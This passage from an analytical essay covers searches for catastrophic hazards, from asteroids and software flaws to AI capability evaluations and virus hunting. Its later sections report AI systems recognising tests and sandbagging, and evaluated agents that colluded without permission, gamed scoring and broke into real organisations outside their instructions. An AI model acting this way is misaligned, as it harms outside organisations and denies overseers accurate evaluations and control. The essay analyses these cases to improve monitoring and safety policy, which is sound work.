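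If new hazards stop appearing, the search eventually removes all the existing ones, ending the danger. It therefore matters a great deal whether a real set of hazards is fixed or keeps gaining new ones, and people have run long searches through both kinds of set.

### Asteroids, a nearly fixed stock

Asteroids that drift into orbits near the Earth typically stay there for millions of years. A new large one probably joins the roughly 900 already there only once in several thousand years. Finding an asteroid is usually enough to rule it out as a threat, because astronomers can calculate its path and nearly always learn that it will miss. One on course to hit would have to be deflected, and someone could misuse the technology for doing that.

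In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than 1 kilometre across, the size that could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, some 20 per cent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). The target was 90 per cent by 2008, and the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that NASA was close to it by 2009. In 2005 Congress added a harder target, which was to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020.

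Nobody can count the asteroids that astronomers haven't found, so the percentages are estimates. One method is to check how many of the asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue. If 95 out of 100 large asteroids are, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete for large asteroids. This method overestimates completeness if the missing asteroids are also the hardest to see. Grav (2023) instead modelled the whole population and simulated the major past and present surveys to estimate what share they would have found at each size. The estimate was about 38 per cent for asteroids larger than 140 metres. Size is also uncertain, since a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small shiny one.

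A NASA count from before November 2025, when the number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes passed 40,000, gives these figures:

| Diameter | Target | Found | Estimated left | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 90% by 2008 | 874 | about 50 | about 95% |
| Over 140 m | 90% by end of 2020 | 11,373 | about 14,000 | about 45% |

The shares are calculated from NASA's counts. Other recent figures for the smaller class are similar. At a House hearing that David describes, the subcommittee's chairman cited a NASA estimate of 44 per cent, and NASA's planetary defence officer said about 40 per cent in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

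This search has clearly reduced the risk. An asteroid over 1 kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once every half a million years. If the 50 or so still undiscovered are no more likely to hit than the rest were, one of them should hit about once every nine million years. This estimate excludes comets from the outer solar system, which can't be catalogued in advance and can arrive with little warning. These comets are rare, but new ones keep arriving, so some risk remains.

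Progress on the smaller asteroids has been slow, mainly for lack of money. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that should meet the 140-metre target after 10 to 12 years of operation. Funding constraints delayed its projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). On that schedule, NASA will reach the target around 2040, about twenty years late. The search can still be completed despite the delay, because almost no new asteroids will appear in the meantime.

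### Do software flaws run out?

Programmers write new code all the time, and some of it adds new flaws that let an attacker crash a system or take it over. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing flaws reduces the number even in existing code.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla doubted that fixing software flaws one by one reduces the total risk. He looked at how often people reported flaws in particular pieces of software and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods. If it did, each fix removed a negligible part of a very large stock of flaws. Announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it before everyone has installed the fix, so searching for flaws could do more harm than good.

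In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) got a more hopeful result from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They followed it for seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and traced each reported flaw back to the version that introduced it. About 62 per cent of the flaws were already in the code when the study began. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) had estimated a faster decline, but he later added a note telling readers to use the slower estimate.

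Later studies disagree with each other. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 flaw reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, and found no sign that fixes were becoming rarer. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They found that both became more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

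These studies all count reported flaws, so they can't show whether the flaws are running out or the search method has found all it can. In 2026 an AI system found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been present through almost all of both OpenBSD studies. In the model, *s* was close to zero for that flaw until someone built a better tool.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often such rediscovery happens.

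For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had kept secret between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year. The exploits and their flaws lasted 6.9 years on average.

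In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected public records of more than 4,300 serious flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and looked for cases in which different people had reported the same one. They estimated that people independently rediscover 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 20 per cent within 90 days.

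Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples. Flaws that a skilled group keeps for its own use are likely to be harder to find than those in public bug reports, and many people search popular browsers for flaws at the same time because companies pay rewards. RAND's method also misses any case in which a second group found the flaw and kept it secret. Out of a thousand flaws that defenders fix, other people would have found about 57 within a year by RAND's figure and 150 to 200 by the other. Neither study shows how many of those people would have been attackers.

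The rate of rediscovery also helps estimate how many flaws there are, just as overlap between surveys does for asteroids. A low rate suggests that many flaws remain, as Rescorla feared. A high rate suggests that fewer remain, but only if the searches are independent. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, explained in his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that he now receives duplicate reports because several people run the same AI tools on his code. Such duplicates don't show that few flaws are left.

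### Faster finding, slower fixing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model to find a flaw. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain one. The model could run the program to check suspected flaws, and another copy then filtered out trivial results.

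About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw. The model also found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that had been there since 2010 and that years of "fuzzing" had missed. In fuzzing, testers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious. About 91 per cent of the checked flaws were real, and 62 per cent were real and serious.

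Repairs are far behind. The figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted in May and Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. For the first nine weeks, the security company Tuskira counted about 25 reports and 1.5 patches a day, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The share of flaws patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled.

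The true backlog could be smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the more than 3,000 reports Anthropic sent without an outside check will be wrong. It could also be larger, because by November outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low patch rate odd and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

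Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and that more than 100 people contributed code. Google fixed 433 in one Chrome update in July, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

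Volunteers and small teams struggle to keep up with security reports. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, received about nine reports a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70, according to a team member's article in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. About one in ten reports over the past year led to a published flaw, but the rest also took expert time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The curl team refused all reports throughout July 2026 so that it could rest.

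A slow repair stage can cancel most of the gain from a fast search. Suppose the search is eleven times as fast as in the original model, with the other numbers unchanged, but people remove each hazard they find at a rate of only 0.09 a year. If a hazard can still trigger between discovery and removal, the chance that it triggers before it is removed is about 11 per cent. That is slightly worse than the original 10 per cent, when the search was slow but removal was immediate. If news of the discovery leaks and makes the hazard three times as likely to trigger during the wait, the chance rises to about 26 per cent.

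Rushing security fixes creates new problems. Li (2017) found that 7 per cent of security fixes failed to fully fix the vulnerability and nearly 5 per cent damaged the software. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that hurried patches may have caused the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations.

### Is the danger falling yet?

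*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws published in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the 48,150 published in all of 2025. Anthropic's programme accounted for only about 0.5 per cent. Most came from other people, many of whom use their own AI tools. The totals somewhat overstate the increase, because two large databases have been adding old flaws that nobody had catalogued (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

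The count of published flaws is a poor measure of danger, since attackers use very few of them. The security company VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4 per cent or so, which means that a doubled total brings about twice as many flaws into use. In July the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase, but by 27 November it had grown by 324 entries for the year, 45 per cent more than the 224 that KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted for 2025. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Better detection could explain part of the rise in exploited flaws, but the figures do not support the idea that attacks are already declining.

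In this model, if a new tool makes defenders and attackers ten times as fast, both *s* and *h* rise tenfold and *h*/(*s* + *h*) stays the same. The same share of flaws ends in an attack, only sooner. Defenders gain only if the tool helps them more than it helps attackers, which is the reasoning behind giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, since they can check new code before releasing it, but warn that the transition could be turbulent. Their long-run expectation is more plausible for a company like Google than for a volunteer project with a queue of unread reports.

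There is little sign so far that the old flaws are running out. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the flaws in Firefox. The curl results show that one search turning up little is weak evidence that few flaws remain. In May, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a carefully tested program, and Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that only one was real, and that it was minor. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release with 22 security fixes, including one for a flaw more serious than any the project had published since 2023.

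New flaws also keep arriving as the amount of software grows, and AI assistants now write a lot of short-lived code whose flaws never reach a public registry. These assistants might eventually write safer code than people do, which would reduce λ, but the registries can't show whether that has started.

One of Mozilla's most encouraging results came from a general change. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's protective "sandbox" by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which a program builds its objects. Mozilla's engineers locked the prototypes by default instead of repairing each case separately. When they later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed, so the change had worked even against flaws that nobody had found.

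### New technologies are more like software

Some hazards, such as the remaining stores of smallpox virus, are close to a fixed list that people can work through, as they can with asteroids. But research keeps adding dangerous technologies. Before scientists could make long mirror proteins, nobody needed rules about a mirror ribosome. A new AI model can also have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. Its skill at breaking into computers came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training.

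Technological hazards share two other features with software flaws. Finding one doesn't remove it, because someone still has to make the repair or enforce the ban. The search may also help people who would misuse its findings, whereas cataloguing an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit Earth.

The comparison has limits. Civilisation-ending hazards are presumably much rarer than software flaws, and nobody has measured how often they appear. If λ is tiny, removing hazards one by one could keep the danger low for a very long time. Bostrom's urn might also contain only a few black balls, and then the inflow would eventually end. On the other hand, a civilisation can't live with a steady stock of existential hazards the way a company lives with software flaws, because the company recovers from most attacks.

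Searching for hazards and removing them is therefore worthwhile even when new ones keep arriving, because it can greatly lower the annual danger, but someone has to fund it indefinitely. In the model, halving λ halves the long-run danger, and doubling *s* or halving *h* does almost as much. As with the three layers of defence, a government should start with whichever is cheapest. Governments can influence the supply of dangerous inventions, unlike the supply of asteroids, by deciding what research to fund and license. They can also lower *h* for hazards that no search has found, for instance by having DNA suppliers check their customers' identities.

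## How can a governing body find threats not yet on its list, and can the search do harm?

Unlike astronomers searching for asteroids, a governing body looking for dangerous new technologies usually doesn't know what they will look like and can't estimate how many it has yet to find. It can ask experts what they see coming, commission an official assessment or test new technologies directly. Some of these searches can themselves do harm by putting a dangerous discovery or ability within reach of people who would misuse it.

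### Asking experts what is coming

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may become important or dangerous. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes one such scan in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

A panel of six recruited 38 participants, mostly natural scientists but also many social scientists, and asked each to nominate two to five issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. Nominations had to be specific. "Gain-of-function research" was too broad, but a particular change in the rules on genetically modified organisms would qualify. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle et al., 2017), which reports the previous scan, explains that broad topics tend to score higher because they contain many narrower ones. After the organisers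 merged duplicates, 83 issues remained.

Each participant then privately gave every issue a different score between 0 and 1,000. Some people score generously and some use only a narrow range, so the organisers converted each person's scores into z-scores, which measure how far a score lies from that person's average relative to how much their scores typically vary. A 700 from someone whose scores average 500 and typically vary by 200 becomes +1, as does an 850 from someone whose scores average 800 and typically vary by 50. The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went on to a workshop.

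Before the workshop, the organisers assigned at least two "cynics" to research each issue. Twenty-five participants met in Cambridge in October 2019 and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until at least three others had. Everyone then scored the issue again, still anonymously, and the 20 highest-scoring issues became the final list.

Eleven of those 20 had ranked outside the top 20 before the discussion, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues conclude that the discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 first-round voters were absent from the second round, so some of the change may reflect the difference in who voted.

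The organisers had also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, compared with about one expected from two ordinary participants. The numbers are tiny, but this is an easy way to stop a group from listing only respectable worries.

On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of any given issue on the final list. A horizon scan therefore mostly collects knowledge that is scattered among specialists, which can be very useful to a government that has none of it. But a scan can't find a hazard that nobody in the group has thought of, and it can easily miss one that a few people have. Neither the 2017 list nor the 2020 list includes mirror life, although Church and Regis had already written about it in *Regenesis*. These scans also cover opportunities, so weapons were considered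 for the same limited places as edible vaccines and pig organs for transplant. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a future scan could focus on catastrophic risks.

They also looked back at several issues from 2017. Participants had expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. Participants had also picked out vaccine "platforms" that scientists can adapt to a new disease, but expected these to take more than ten years to matter. Within three years, developers were using them to make COVID-19 vaccines. The participants had chosen the right issue but badly misjudged its timing, which could be a serious mistake for a government deciding what to prepare for first.

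These are selected examples, and Kemp and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 issues came to nothing. They report better evidence from other fields. Conservation scans identified microplastics about six years before the public took notice, and a review of a long-running healthcare exercise judged 14 of 18 predictions accurate. But a review that starts from a scan's own list can count only false alarms, not misses. Counting misses would require listing the developments that turned out to matter and checking how many the scan had left out.

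### An assessment ordered by law

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version, which would have created an interagency committee to determine the full range of threats to civilisation. The final law gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The law, as set out in the US Code, required them to report within a year and then every ten years. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and for "a comprehensive list" of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.

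The two agencies commissioned the assessment from RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. These closely follow the examples Congress gave in the Act, with its "emerging technologies" narrowed to AI and synthetic biology. For each threat, the RAND team searched databases of published research and summarised what it found. This is a sensible way to assess known threats, but it doesn't look for unknown ones. Willis and colleagues accept that other threats could emerge at any time and call for continued scanning.

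They also chose not to organise the assessment around probabilities. Some risks can be estimated from geological records. A supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, so the chance of an eruption over 30 years is about 0.2 per cent. An object 3 kilometres across hits the Earth about once every 10 million years, so the chance over the same period is about three in a million. But published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and Willis and colleagues consider the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. A total risk estimate would therefore depend almost entirely on which of these estimates it included.

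Willis and colleagues describe how each catastrophe could unfold and where someone could intervene, instead of giving the total Congress had asked for. That is defensible, but the risks with the best numbers are natural ones that they expect to stay level or fall over the next decade. The risks that seem to be rising come from human activity, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) dates the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline. The warning about mirror life appeared in *Science* that December, too late to be included. The next report isn't due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for biotechnology or AI. Even so, the United States may be ahead of most countries. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global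 catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem*, no government had yet made a systematic effort to understand such risks, and the American Act could serve as a blueprint.

### Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities

With AI, people can test the technology itself by running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Success shows that the system has the ability, but failure could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the test was poor, so the results give only a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

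Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, use a mathematical model to work out how late testers are likely to notice a dangerous ability. They place dangers on a single scale, where *y* is the level of danger and *yₜ* is the level that the newest system has really reached. The function *r*(*y*), which they call test sensitivity, measures how much effective testing there is around each level. Suppose a government wants to know when systems pass a threshold *y\**. The probability that testers still haven't noticed is

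P(unnoticed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *yₜ*

Only tests with a difficulty between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal that the system has passed the threshold. Passing an easier test doesn't show this, and the system will fail harder ones. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula becomes e^(−*k*(*yₜ* − *y\**)), and on average testers notice the crossing when the system is about 1/*k* levels past the threshold.

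Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and AI systems rise by one level every six months. For each of three sets of tests, the table shows the chance that testers still haven't noticed that the systems have crossed the threshold.

| Time since crossing | Strong tests (*r* = 2) | Weak tests (*r* = 0.5) | Strong tests, but none between levels 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 78% | 100% |
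| 6 months | 14% | 61% | 100% |
| 12 months | 2% | 37% | 14% |
| 18 months | Under 1% | 22% | 2% |

With strong tests throughout, the average delay is three months. Leaving a gap of one level just above the threshold raises it to nine months. Weak tests with no gap also take about nine months when they detect the crossing, but they have an 8 per cent chance of missing it by level 10. A gap in the wrong place can therefore delay discovery as much as making every test a quarter as sensitive.

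Bova and colleagues also consider what happens if testers run out of money or ideas and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40 per cent with the weak tests and about 10 per cent with the strong ones. If the threshold lies above level 6, the chance is more than 80 per cent in both cases.

One recommendation is to divide the testing budget between tests near the level that systems have already reached and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who look only for current dangers will be unprepared for a sudden jump. But if the whole budget goes to tests for severe dangers, nobody will see systems approaching that level, and the lack of bad news might persuade a government to cut the budget. Commercial competition can make this worse. If companies pay for good tests early on and then lose interest, their estimates of danger will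 look accurate for years, until the systems become too advanced for the tests.

Faster progress makes the delay shorter in months, but the systems are just as far past the threshold when someone notices, and testers have had less time to write new tests. The model also assumes that someone tests every advance. Testing only twice a year could add up to six months to the delays above.

The model's single scale of danger is a big simplification, since a system may be excellent at hacking and hopeless at biology. A government could use a separate scale for each kind of danger, but it would need enough tests on every scale. The model also leaves out false alarms, and Bova and colleagues admit that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out. The model is more useful for showing where a gap would do harm than for predicting an actual delay.

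### What the tests have missed

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete by how long skilled people need for them. In May 2026 it could estimate only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. This is much like the model's case in which sensitivity falls above level 6.

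A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI systems about a thousand transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best system would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for systems to tell tests from real use.

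A system that recognises a test won't necessarily hide anything, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied how hard it would be to catch one that did. In an exercise it described in late 2025, one team prepared several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify the underperformers but couldn't do so reliably. Briefly training the models on a correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved the other models, so it didn't show which ones had been underperforming.

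This weakens one of the model's more reassuring results, that enough tests will eventually catch almost everything. The formula treats each test as a new chance of detection, but if a system can recognise all the tests in the same way, adding more may achieve very little. The most capable systems are likely to be the best at recognising tests.

### Hunting for unknown viruses

A search can also do harm when it finds a real threat, because spreading true information can be dangerous. Bostrom calls this danger an information hazard. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror life accepted some of it when they published their reasoning, because people who might want to build a mirror organism could read it too.

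Publishing is easier to justify when someone can fix the problem quickly. A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the programmers privately and wait for a repair before telling everyone else. Nobody can protect eight billion people from a new virus that way, and a vaccine takes months at best. This is why collecting unknown viruses has been so controversial.

In 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started PREDICT, a programme that looked for viruses in wild animals before they could infect people. It spent about $200 million over roughly a decade and found around a thousand new viruses. In 2021 USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, which had a budget of $125 million and aimed to find 8,000 to 12,000 more. Scientists would also have tested which of them seemed able to spread among people. USAID ended DEEP VZN early, in 2023. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported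 that White House officials had privately raised concerns about the programme's safety.

Collectors and laboratory workers could catch the viruses they study. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries more that the findings could help an attacker. If scientists show that a particular virus could cause a pandemic and publish its genetic sequence, people with the right training could order the DNA and build the virus. Until then, an attacker wouldn't know which of the many viruses in nature to choose.

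Suppose, using invented numbers, that wild animals carry 1,000 viruses that could cause a pandemic, and that one of them does so every 25 years. Any particular virus then has a 1 in 25,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Now suppose scientists identify one of these viruses, 5,000 people have the skill to build it, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of releasing it in a given year. The yearly chance of a deliberate release is then 1 in 2,000, more than twelve times the natural risk from that virus. Identifying it would therefore add more risk than even a perfect defence against its natural outbreaks could remove.

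But if each person's chance is 1 in a billion, the yearly risk of a release is only an eighth of the natural risk. Identifying the virus would then be worthwhile if it let doctors prevent more than an eighth of the natural risk. Nobody knows each person's real chance, so people who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to identify the virus.

Defenders of virus hunting reply that natural outbreaks will happen whether or not anyone looks for the viruses. PREDICT also trained thousands of people in about 30 countries, and their skills are useful against any disease. Collected viruses can also help scientists test drugs. In 2017, researchers in the United States showed that remdesivir worked in cell cultures against several coronaviruses, including some known only from bats. Doctors had the drug ready to try when COVID-19 arrived.

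The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen doubt that these surveys can predict pandemics. In 2018 they argued that governments should instead watch for infections in people who live or work close to animals. The number of undiscovered viruses strengthens their case. Supporters of a worldwide survey estimated that same year that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million from the main families of concern, and DEEP VZN would have found less than 1 per cent of them.

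Monitoring people also produces less dangerous information, because it identifies viruses that are already spreading. A compromise would be to keep collecting samples but skip the laboratory tests that rank unknown viruses by their ability to cause a pandemic. This would give up some early work on vaccines. Vaccines that protect against a whole family of viruses would recover part of the loss, since their developers don't need to know which member is the most dangerous.

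### The rules on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial ones make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading, usually to find out whether nature could do the same. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations public health workers should look for in wild birds. An American advisory board first asked that the key details not be published, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

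In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Several laboratory accidents that summer and the discovery of the forgotten smallpox vials had weakened confidence in official safety measures. The pause lasted until December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services then reviewed proposals likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but only a handful over the next several years.

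In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lowest estimate is more than three million times higher than his. Some difference was justified, because Fouchier's laboratory had unusually good protection. But his figure is reliable only if his calculation is right, and the chance that it contains a mistake is surely much higher than 1 in 33 billion.

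The 2017 rules also left out natural pathogens, however dangerous, and applied only to those that scientists had enhanced. A team might need a special review to test whether a virus it had altered could spread between mammals, but not to run the same test on an unaltered virus from a bat. If the bat virus could spread, that information could be just as dangerous.

In May 2024 the White House published a policy covering more pathogens and more kinds of experiment, to take effect a year later. President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. His executive order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and ended funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis.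 Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

Many virologists argue that "gain of function" is too vague for a rule, because it also describes routine work on vaccines and drug resistance. The tuberculosis suspensions are a reasonable example. A better rule would depend on what an experiment is likely to reveal or create, whether or not anyone has altered the organism. Reviewers would have to judge this before the work starts, because they can't withdraw a result once many people have read it.

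### Asteroids that someone could aim

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro applied similar reasoning to planetary defence. A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than are on course to hit it, so a hostile government would have many to choose from. Sagan and Ostro judged from the history of the twentieth century that misuse could be a greater danger than a natural impact.

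The success of the asteroid survey has strengthened part of their argument. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid wider than 1 kilometre will hit the Earth is now about 1 in 90,000 per century, so even a perfect deflection system can't reduce the risk from those asteroids by more than that. If the system created a greater chance than that of someone aiming a large asteroid at the Earth, it would do more harm than good as a defence against them. Deflecting smaller asteroids and comets would add to the benefits, though most of the smaller asteroids would cause only regional disasters.

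But misuse would be difficult. Engineers protecting the Earth only have to make an asteroid miss, and can push it in any of several directions, while an attacker has to guide it to a small, moving target. That would probably take many years, during which astronomers could watch and other countries would have time to push the asteroid back. A government that wants to kill millions of people can use nuclear weapons far sooner. These are strong replies, but they depend on more than one country being able to respond.

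Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to continue the survey but wait to build deflection systems until they found a real threat. Astronomers would usually have decades of warning before a large asteroid hit, but they might not for a comet. NASA later found a fairly safe way to test deflection. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Neither body threatened the Earth, and the collision was too weak to change that.

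### When AI tests reached real organisations

In 2026 AI companies found that the tests themselves could hurt outsiders. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and had attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

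METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill, but the most alarming result was how many agents had worked together without permission.

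On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest case dated from April. Code from one of the models had run on 15 outside systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident.

The UK AI Security Institute obtained a similar warning without harming anyone. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute reported in September that the model had attacked simulated targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

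Defenders of these evaluations can argue that the models already had the abilities, and that it is better to find them in a test than after millions of people have access. This is persuasive as long as a failed test would do much less damage than testing helps to prevent. Hugging Face, for example, could recover from a break-in. But a test offers much less protection if one escape could cause the full catastrophe, as with a trial of a contagious pathogen or a system that copied itself widely and that nobody could shut down.

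A well-isolated simulation is the obvious safeguard, but the more artificial the setting, the easier it may be for a system to recognise the test. Evaluators can make the simulation more realistic by copying real networks in detail, which is expensive, or by allowing some contact with the outside world, which brings back the danger.

They can also watch the tests more closely. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and Anthropic's earliest case went undisclosed for more than three months. Evaluators could monitor messages between agents and stop a test automatically if an agent tries to reach an outside system. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the incidents, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders would have less reason to explain away a warning.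 Bova and colleagues note that staff working to a tight deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and then spend their remaining effort defending that decision.

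## What do late responses and false alarms cost?

A government needs time to act on a warning, even one it believes, and Bostrom argues that it may not have enough. Countries first have to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, settle the details and set up institutions to carry it out. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. The time between a threat becoming obvious and defences being needed could be much shorter than this process takes.

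Bostrom adds that this interval "could even be negative", meaning the defences would have to be in place before everyone could see the danger. That might happen if people can keep denying the danger, or if officials can't explain it without teaching others how to cause it. He imagines a laboratory publishing a biology paper and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass killing. A government might then have only hours or days to respond.

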